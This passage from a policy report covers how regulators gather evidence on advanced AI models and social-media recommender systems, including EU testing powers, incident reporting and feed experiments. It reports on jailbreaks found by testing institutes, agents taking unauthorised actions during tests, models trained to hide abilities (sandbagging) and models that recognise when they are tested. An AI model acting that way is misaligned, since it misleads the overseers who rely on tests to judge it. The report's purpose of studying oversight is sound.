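> 4. Every presentation to senior managers about night-time use by under-18s.
> 5. For anything you cannot provide, where you searched and who can confirm this.
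>
> Send complete documents. Mark any passage you consider a trade secret and explain why.

The request for abandoned changes is the most important. If the platform tested a gentler ranking and rejected it because viewing fell, the test results would show that a safer design was available and how much it reduced viewing. The 99th percentile would show heavy use that an average hides. The last item makes it harder for the platform to claim that data is missing when it hasn't searched carefully.

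The Commission asked X for similar material in January 2025, requesting internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It separately ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of that year. A regulator should issue a preservation order before or alongside a detailed request, because the company can tell from the request which files matter. The request should also be no wider than its purpose requires. A request for "all documents about ranking" would risk a court challenge, or the delivery of several million files, more than the regulator has time to read.

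### Incident reports

An information request works only when the regulator knows there is something to ask about, so AI laws also require developers to report serious failures. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to do so "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines. METR's comparison and the state laws give the following rules:

| Law | What the developer reports | Deadline |
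|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York and Illinois | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it |

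All three states require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose logs on 1 March suggest that a model has escaped its developer's control and injured someone, and the developer confirms this on 20 March. If the logs support a reasonable belief that this happened, the deadline in New York and Illinois is 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, making the deadline 4 April. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor had proposed the Californian rule, but that legislators won the shorter period and the "reasonably believe" test.

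All three states define an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The other two triggers are actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, developers might not have had to report the episodes disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents acted on real computer systems without permission during tests. If an agent broke into an outside company's server by mistake, the incident would not qualify unless the agent hurt someone or deceived its developer. The EU code would be more likely to cover it, as a serious cybersecurity breach. State lawmakers could close much of this gap by adding near misses and unauthorised access to outside systems to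 the definition, perhaps with a longer reporting deadline for minor cases.

Under the EU code, developers must follow their first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role in it and the root cause. Signatories must also monitor news reports and incident databases for problems they have missed. California requires little more than the date, a short plain statement and the reason the event qualifies for reporting, and it makes later corrections optional. New York's regulator can issue rules that add requirements, including for information after an incident.

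Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear punishment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has given an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts remain about how this will work in practice. The states keep individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to say how many incidents developers have reported there or what officials have learned from them.

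Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act has a general duty to report that a ranking change has gone wrong. Harm from a feed can seldom be tied to a single date, which would make such a duty harder to write. Facebook, for example, took about a year to recognise the effects of its 2018 ranking change. A law could set a measurable trigger for the duty, such as a sharp rise in children's reports of self-harm videos after a ranking change.

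### Audits at the company's expense

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties, including the risk assessment, and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall result is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not.

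The DSA bars auditors from tying their fee to the result and from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit, and it requires them to rotate after ten years. But the platform still chooses the firm, so an auditor that wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient. In the first round, EY audited both Meta and Google. Auditors had few official standards to apply and often relied on benchmarks and definitions that the platforms supplied, so a "positive" conclusion could mean that a platform had met its own reading of the law.

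The Online Safety Act offers a better model in this respect. Ofcom can require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. Ofcom sets the questions, and the company must help the expert and pay for the report. Such a report is better suited to investigating a specific suspicion than a yearly check of every duty. An expert might, for example, establish why a platform's age estimates fail for one group of children. The expert may still hope for work from the same companies, but does not depend on them for this appointment.

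US states took longer to adopt audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the vetoed bill SB 1047 included annual audits and a 72-hour reporting deadline, but SB 53 dropped the audits and relaxed the deadline. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that Dougherty (2026) describes as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

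The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will check whether a developer followed the required procedures. METR points out that they will not check whether the developer's models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. It may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can limit note-taking.

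However, the state may not see everything the auditor wrote. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer must send officials a redacted report, and whatever officials later request is also subject to redactions. Officials need the full report, and it would help if they could also choose the auditor and add their own questions.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees can reveal information that regulators did not think to request. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's 2018 ranking change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to US authorities and journalists in 2021. The documents were valuable partly because staff had written them for colleagues rather than for a regulator.

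SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues. A developer cannot use a contract to stop them from making these reports, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the company's actions. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

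The whistleblower rules also define an incident slightly more broadly, including theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, which the company itself has no duty to report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not necessarily of dangers that break no law. Illinois may protect more kinds of disclosure. METR notes that the state's amended whistleblower act does not specify who may receive a report, so it could protect a report to a journalist.

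The AI Office runs an online whistleblower tool, and according to METR, EU law protects people with EU employment contracts from retaliation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* invites companies that build products on a model to complain if its developer breaks the Act's rules. These companies may notice a change in the model's behaviour before officials do, but a company that depends on one supplier may be reluctant to complain.

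## Inspecting and testing an advanced AI model

A regulator can learn from documents and complaints only what a company, its staff or its customers have noticed. Testing can reveal abilities and faults that nobody has recorded. The EU can now compel a developer to open a model for testing, whereas the American and British testing institutes need the developer's consent. So far, the two institutes have published far more results than the EU has.

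### An evaluation from start to finish

Before a public institute tests whether a new model that can act as an agent could be used for hacking, it has to turn that general worry into a question a test can answer, such as whether someone with basic computer skills could use the model to take over a small company's network within a day. The institute should also decide in advance which result would count as dangerous, because people who have already seen the scores will be tempted to argue about what they mean.

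The institute and the developer then agree on which version of the model the institute will test, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and who may publish the results. Developers often keep changing a model until the day it launches, so the institute should record the exact version, its standing instructions and its tools. The institute also needs a large enough usage allowance, because an ordinary customer's limit could cut off a test of hundreds of long tasks.

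The institute must protect the model from theft, because a thief who copied its parameters could run it without any safeguards. It might therefore work on the developer's premises or over a restricted connection. It must also stop the model from doing harm during the test, usually by confining it to an isolated network. Even experienced testers can get this wrong, as the UK AI Security Institute showed when it disclosed nineteen unauthorised actions by agents during its own tests.

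To test for the dangerous ability, the institute builds a copy of a small company's network, gives the model hacking tools and lets it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The higher figures matter for an attacker who can easily retry. The institute could also measure how much the model helps beginners by comparing volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only ordinary internet access. This is a more direct test but takes longer.

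The institute tests the safeguards separately, by trying to get harmful help from the version that customers will use, despite its trained refusals and the filters that screen questions and answers. A method that defeats these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is more informative than the share of requests the model refuses, which is a poor measure because an attacker needs only one method that works.

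The institute gives the developer enough detail to reproduce each fault and publishes a version without the details needed to carry out the attack. After the developer makes changes, the institute repeats the attack and tries variations, since a hasty repair may block only the original wording. Giving the model new tools or training it further can justify another test. A testing body may not have the power to delay a release after a bad result.

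### What each level of access can show

| Access | What testers can do | What they can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Whether a customer can get harmful help from the current version | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Without safeguards | Do the same with refusals and filters removed or reduced | What the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
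| White-box | Examine the internal calculations and retrain the model | Whether it has weaknesses or abilities that ordinary questions miss | What many of the internal signals mean |
| Staff and training records | Question engineers and read data, logs and earlier test results | Where a fault came from and what the company knew | How the model will behave in situations nobody has tried |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* against relying on the first level of access. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, so they may miss rare failures. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, which makes it hard to tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. Nor can they rely on the model's explanation of an answer, because it may not match how the model produced that answer.

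White-box access lets testers search more efficiently for requests that cause failures, by calculating how small changes to a request would affect the answer. They can also retrain the model briefly on a task it seemed unable to do. If a few examples are enough for it to succeed, it probably had most of the ability already.

Developers worry that deeper access will expose their models' parameters and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that testers can run white-box tools remotely without downloading the parameters, or work at a secure site. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but do not remove it, so a regulator should ask for white-box access only when it needs that access to answer its question.

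White-box access does not guarantee the right answer either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led by the UK institute. One team prepared five models, training some of them to hide their abilities in certain circumstances, and a second team tried to identify which ones. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal workings looked more promising but was still unreliable. Retraining on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the models that were hiding abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

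For the question about hacking a small company, the institute would want a version without safeguards to measure the model's ability, and the customer version to measure how well the safeguards work. White-box access would be worth requesting if the scores were suspiciously low. Training records would help show whether the training data included the test tasks, which could make the scores too high.

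### What Article 92 allows

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the AI Act's provision on testing, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is "insufficient"
- to investigate systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, "in particular" after a formal warning from the scientific panel

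The first purpose covers any general-purpose model, but the AI Office must ask for information before it can test. The second covers only models classed as posing systemic risk, and the Office can test these without first requesting information. The words "in particular" mean that the Office does not have to wait for a warning from the panel. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

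The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers under Article 91.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows access to the model's weights, the computers that host it and its internal state while it runs, which testers may alter as well as inspect. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and it can set minimum speeds and usage allowances. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust the model to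 pass them.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported these broad access powers in its comments on the draft. A developer could object in court that Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, but the phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems wide enough to cover both. The regulation also requires the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a request for weights would be easiest to defend if the Commission explained why it could not answer its question through black-box testing.

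The Commission may appoint experts to do the testing. They must have suitable expertise and be independent of AI developers. The Commission has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The developer can object to a particular expert but has no veto. The twelve-month check could be awkward, because many of the most experienced private testers work under contract to developers.

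Neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly lets the Commission compel engineers to answer questions. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, and it can demand documents under Article 91. It may therefore get the parameters and the training records but still need cooperation to learn why the engineers made a particular choice. The rules set no deadline for finishing an evaluation and do not require the Commission to publish its findings.

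### Does it reach a model before release?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not state this and refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so whether the Commission can do so depends on when the Act as a whole begins to apply.

Three provisions of the AI Act count against the press account. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, meaning they make them available there for the first time. The article also excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or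 prototyping before they reach the market.

Other parts of the rules suggest that the Act applies at an earlier stage. The duty to notify the Commission about a large training run can arise before the model is finished. The code of practice calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows interim measures to stop a model being made available on the market if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act.

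A developer can therefore have duties before release, but it is unclear whether the Commission has the right to test a model at that stage. The July regulation implements the Act and cannot widen it. The power to keep a model off the market is also different from the power to examine it.

A model may legally be on the market before its public launch. A limited preview for customers in the EU should count. According to Recital 97 in the EU AI Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model also counts once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this covers much internal use, because companies usually connect a model to tools and other software before staff work with it. The Act exempts models made and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, but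 on Pistillo's narrow reading, a model that also helped with personnel or legal work would not qualify.

This argument is plausible but has weak points. A preamble can guide a court's reading of a law but cannot override its articles. The Act also defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", so a developer whose staff used a model only in California could say that it had done neither. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, for instance when the company shares research results with European staff. However, that provision mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models.

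The Commission has a better case for testing an unreleased update. Its guidelines, which Freshfields has summarised, treat later development of a model by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle. If the original model is already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that the update is too. This argument would not cover a model from a new main training run.

Under the current text, the Commission can compel tests of a model once customers in the EU have it, and perhaps once the developer relies on it internally. It probably cannot compel a test of a finished model that remains purely in development, though no court has settled the question. The companies may agree to earlier tests. A legislature that wants compulsory testing before release should say so in the testing provision.

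### Use of the power so far

The Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it requested information from developers and put extra questions to those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that developers reduce the risks (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

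By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. This is unsurprising, since the power was only four months old and the Commission can test for compliance only after a developer has answered an information request inadequately. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some of the preparation, including a 60-member scientific panel and the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to advise on testing. Until the Commission uses the power, it is unclear how quickly developers will provide access or how a court will treat a refusal.

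### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models for longer than the AI Office, but under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

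The following results come from statements that CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, and from the UK institute's evaluations of April 2026.

| What the institutes tested | Access | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security (CAISI) | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session, with about 50% success | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
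| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (UK) | Unreleased safeguards, versions without some protections and the safety monitor's reasoning | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | OpenAI changed its software, filters and enforcement |
| Anthropic's safeguards (both) | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | A universal jailbreak and ways of disguising harmful requests | Anthropic repaired the faults and redesigned part of the system |
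| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability (UK) | The preview model | It completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | A measure of ability, with no fault to repair |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking (UK) | A version with safeguards | A universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a set-up error kept the institute from confirming the final version |

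The first three rows are good evidence that outside testers find faults developers have missed, and that voluntary cooperation can get them fixed quickly. The two flaws CAISI found looked harmless separately, and testers had to combine ordinary software weaknesses with a way of hijacking the agent. The last row shows why retesting matters, because the developer made a repair but the public got no independent confirmation that it worked.

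Most of the published statements omit the number of days testers had with each version, though OpenAI dates the UK institute's work on its biological safeguards from May 2025, so those tests went on for months. Most also lack a full list of reported faults and their outcomes. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise successful repairs, so these examples cannot show how often developers leave faults unrepaired. An agreement could require a public table of access requested, access refused, testing days and the status of each repair, with dangerous details removed.

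According to the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had found a way past the safeguards of every system it attacked. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. Safeguards can therefore improve a great deal without becoming secure. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the institute's testing.

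An institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. CAISI ran models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own computers and published its evaluation in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has a mandate to support American industry, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

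Few governments could currently match this work. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation and verification. A compulsory testing power has little value unless the regulator can find people able to use it.

### What capability tests can miss

Testers often have little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and warned that this limited its conclusions. The 30-day US review window introduced in 2026 would still be short for a study with human volunteers. The voluntary agreements allow testers to start earlier with an unfinished version and continue after launch. But an early version may differ from the released one, and faults found after launch have already reached the public.

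Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks work particularly poorly for agents. An agent's abilities depend on its tools and permissions, which a company may change the week after a test. A law could require retesting whenever a developer gives an agent a significant new permission, such as control of a bank account.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK institute gave models different amounts of computation for simulated attacks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The higher limit required more money but no extra skill. A tester using the lower limit would have understated what a determined attacker could achieve.

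A success in a capability test proves more than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but if it fails, another tester might still succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little retraining. Institutes can spend at least as much on a test as a plausible attacker would, and treat a near miss as a warning. They should also publish the budget and number of attempts so that readers can judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

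Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work. Such remarks make good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though they do not prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. White-box access may also help them see whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, but no method is yet dependable for every model.

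Even a perfect test before public release may come too late to prevent harm from internal use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its launch. Developers could invite testers in before giving staff wide access, but Article 92 may not let the Commission require this.

One proposal, "embedded evaluation", would place outside testers within a company for an extended period and give them access to unreleased models, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They could see how a model behaved in internal use and learn about new training methods in advance. But they might become too close to the company to judge it independently, so they would need protection when they reported unwelcome findings, and perhaps regular rotation.

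The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on embedding testers at AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long testers should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and when a company may delay or redact their reports.

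## Inspecting and testing a recommender system

An institute can put an AI model on an isolated network and test it for weeks. A recommender system does little away from its platform, because what it shows depends on what millions of people have recently posted and watched. An inspector can read the company's records and question its engineers, but learning how the system affects people requires comparing people who used different versions of it.

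### What an inspector should ask to see

Suppose again that the Commission suspects a short-video platform's feed of keeping teenagers up after midnight. Commission inspectors could ask for the source code, but they would learn little from it without the trained model and current settings, as with X's published code. Large platforms also run many A/B tests at once, so two teenagers who open the app at the same moment may get different rankings from the same code.

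The inspectors should start with the list of actions the system predicts and the weight on each. They also need to know how much each action typically contributes to a video's score, which depends on its predicted probability as well as its weight. If predicted viewing time supplies most of the score for users under 18, a safeguard that adjusts the weight on "likes" will make little difference. The inspectors also need the ranking rules outside the scoring formula, such as filters, limits on repeated topics and boosts for particular accounts. A rule that promotes calmer videos late at night would count in the platform's favour if it is switched on for teenagers.

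Launch documents are the papers in which staff propose a ranking change and managers approve it. They may record the purpose of the change, the test results and any objections from colleagues. Inspectors should choose a sample of launches themselves from the platform's log of changes, because the platform would pick flattering ones. For each launch, inspectors need the A/B test results, including those for versions that managers rejected.

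Some platforms also keep a long-running comparison group, or "holdout", of a small share of users who stay on an older or simpler version while everyone else gets the updates. Twitter ran a test of its recommender on 5% of its users worldwide for several years, according to *How the DSA can enable a public science* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024). A holdout may provide the only evidence of the combined effect of dozens of small changes.

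An inspector on the premises can also ask an engineer to open a test account and explain, step by step, why the system ranked a particular video first. This would reveal an out-of-date document faster than another exchange of letters.

### Five ways to test a feed

| Method | Does it involve real users? | Does it need the company's help? | Can it show cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | No | No | Only for what the feed shows |
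| Data donated by users | Yes, volunteers | Little or none | Not by itself |
| Researcher access to platform data | Yes, potentially all users | Yes | Seldom, unless the data include experiments |
| The company's own experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for outcomes the company measured |
| Experiments the regulator orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, for outcomes the regulator chose |

A test account is a profile that investigators create and control, often with software that scrolls, pauses and "likes" as a person might. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) explains that outside researchers often rely on such accounts because controlled experiments require direct access to the platform. In *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), Baker, Ging and Andreasen set up ten accounts on blank phones to see what TikTok and YouTube Shorts would recommend. Every account that posed as male received anti-feminist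 or other extreme content within 23 minutes, whether or not it had searched for any.

To investigate late-night use, officials could register accounts as 14-year-olds and compare the videos each account receives at 4 p.m. and 1 a.m. They would learn what the platform serves, but not whether a real teenager would keep watching, because the officials' script decides when the account stops. Test accounts are better suited to duties that concern the app itself. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8* reports that in 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram make it hard to choose a feed that does not use profiling, which an official can largely check on a phone.

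Donated data come from real people, who download their own history or install a browser extension that records what they see. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a viewing log doesn't show why somebody was watching. Tech Policy Press' *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* points out that a run of body-image videos at 11 p.m. could be a harmful spiral or the result of a deliberate search.

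With access to the platform's records, researchers can study all its users instead of a few volunteers, but the extra data does not show what caused what. Teenagers who open the app at 1 a.m. may sleep badly because of it, or they may open it because they can't sleep. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the same difficulty with depression and social media use, and concludes that if researchers cannot overcome it, experiments on the platform may be the only reliable way to audit a feed's effects.

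An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users at random to different versions of the system. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in sleep, mood and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the version they used or from chance. Companies run these tests routinely, and some concern well-being. In a 2021 test on Instagram, hiding the number of "likes" reduced a measure of negative social comparison by 2%, according to Knott and colleagues. They add that platforms have little commercial reason to test for harm or to publish the results, so the test a regulator needs may not exist.

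A regulator could fill that gap by ordering an experiment. It might have the platform reduce the weight on viewing time after midnight for a random group of teenagers, then compare their late-night use with that of a similar group on the normal feed. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* argues that experiments give regulators the strongest evidence on whether to intervene and which intervention would work. Because the platform would run the test, the regulator would need the assignment records and raw results to check that it was done properly.

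### What experiments on real feeds have found

Researchers have gained access to feeds in several ways. Huszár and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), analysed the long-running test that Twitter had set up for its own purposes. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments, including one that Guess and colleagues published in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

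The two experiments on X did not need the company's help. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared on screen. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) asked people to use one of the two feeds that X already offered.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Length | Main result |
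|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (Huszár and colleagues) | 5% of users worldwide | Some had a chronological feed, others a ranked one | Several years | The ranked feed showed far more political content |
| Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | Some moved to a chronological feed | Three months | They spent less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change |
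| X, 2025 (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | Ten days | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100 |
| X, 2026 (Gauthier and colleagues) | 4,965 | Random assignment to the ranked or chronological feed | Seven weeks | Switching to the ranked feed made some views more conservative; switching away had little effect |

A regulator could use the Meta experiment to prove that ranking affects what people see and how long they stay, but not that it changes their politics. The experiment does not rule out a wider political effect either, because most of the participants' friends were still using the ranked feed, and politicians and publishers were still writing for it.

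The ranked feed also changed during the experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) reported that Meta had introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, and that users' views of untrustworthy news fell by at least 24%. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable at the start, but the ranked-feed group used an unusually cautious version for part of the study, so the result may not hold for an ordinary month. A regulator that orders a test should therefore require a dated log of every other ranking change and could ask the platform to postpone major ones.

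The Meta project also depended on the company's goodwill. Only Meta's staff could handle the raw data, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission". A regulator with the legal power to order such work would not need the company's permission, but it would still depend on the company's engineers.

The 2025 experiment on X is more precise, because the researchers changed only one element of the feed. It provides good evidence that exposure to hostile posts can affect attitudes, and that outsiders can show this without the platform's cooperation. However, it relied on a browser extension, which cannot reorder the feed inside a phone app, where many teenagers watch short videos. It also lasted only ten days, so it cannot establish the effects of a year of exposure.

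Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning off X's algorithmic feed did not reverse its effects because people kept following the activists they had found through it. The experiment found no significant effect on hostility between parties or on which party people identified with, so a regulator could cite it as evidence that the feed shifts particular opinions, but not that it increases polarisation in general. It is also weaker evidence about X today, because the company has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023.

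### How many users a test needs

Suppose that 10.0% of the platform's teenage users are on it after midnight on a typical night, and the Commission wants to know whether a new ranking raises this to 10.5%. If the platform has 10 million teenage users in the EU, the difference is 50,000 teenagers a night. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

users per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

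Here p is the starting rate (0.10) and d is the smallest difference worth detecting (0.005). The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the ranking has no effect ("5% significance"). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size ("80% power"). The result is:

2 × 7.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 56,000

By the same formula, a test with 1,000 volunteers per group could reliably detect only a rise of about 3.8 points, to 13.8%. (A fuller formula, which allows for slightly more variation in the second group, gives about 58,000 users and 4.1 points.) If the true rise were half a point, the small study would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant difference. The platform could then truthfully say that an independent study had found no significant effect.

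Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. If half the volunteers given the new feed never use it, the average difference between the groups falls by about half, so the study needs four times as many people.

A university would struggle to recruit 112,000 teenagers for the two groups, but the platform could fill both with just over 1% of its teenage users. A regulator therefore usually needs the company's own testing system to detect small effects on large populations.

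The regulator should also choose the main outcome before the test begins. A regulator that checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm if the ranking has no effect. Conversely, a platform could emphasise whichever outcomes did not change.

### What short tests miss

Companies often run A/B tests for only a few weeks to decide whether to launch a change. A teenager may take longer than that to develop the habit of checking the app in bed. People can also use a new feature heavily at first and then lose interest.

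Short tests can also miss small effects that add up. If 20 ranking changes each raise late-night use by 0.05 points, together they raise it by one point. Detecting the effect of any single change would take about 5.6 million users per group. A holdout group kept on the old version throughout could reveal the combined effect with about 14,000 users per group. This is a strong reason for regulators to require platforms to keep one.

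Spillover between users can hide part of an effect. For example, a new ranking might raise late-night use from 10.0% to 10.8% among the teenagers who get it. If they send videos to friends in the comparison group, and that group's rate rises to 10.3% as a result, the measured difference is 0.5 percentage points, although the real effect on the teenagers with the new ranking is 0.8.

Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole towns or schools to one version, but people in the same place tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less information. With 100 users in each place and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the test would need 1 + (99 × 0.01) = 1.99 times as many users, or about 111,000 per group instead of 56,000. The test would still not capture how creators respond. If 1% of users have a feed that favours longer videos, few creators will change what they make,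 but many might if everyone had it.

A test can also keep affecting users after it ends, because the recommender system learns from what they do during it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with a platform's temporary campaign, which was intended for the public good. The campaign changed how people used the platform, and the recommender system learned from the new behaviour. It kept showing them a different mix of content after the campaign ended, and they used the platform more. Measuring only the immediate response would have missed these later effects.

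Some harms appear slowly and outside the app. Lost sleep may affect a teenager's health or school results only after months, and the platform records neither. The users harmed most may also delete the app and drop out of the data. A long-term test therefore needs surveys that continue after users leave and, where families agree, perhaps links to health or school records.

### What the DSA allows, and how officials have used it

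Article 40 of the DSA lets the Commission, or the national regulator in the country where a platform is based, demand data to check compliance. Either can also require the platform to explain how it designs and tests its recommender system. The same article gives outside researchers two ways to get data.

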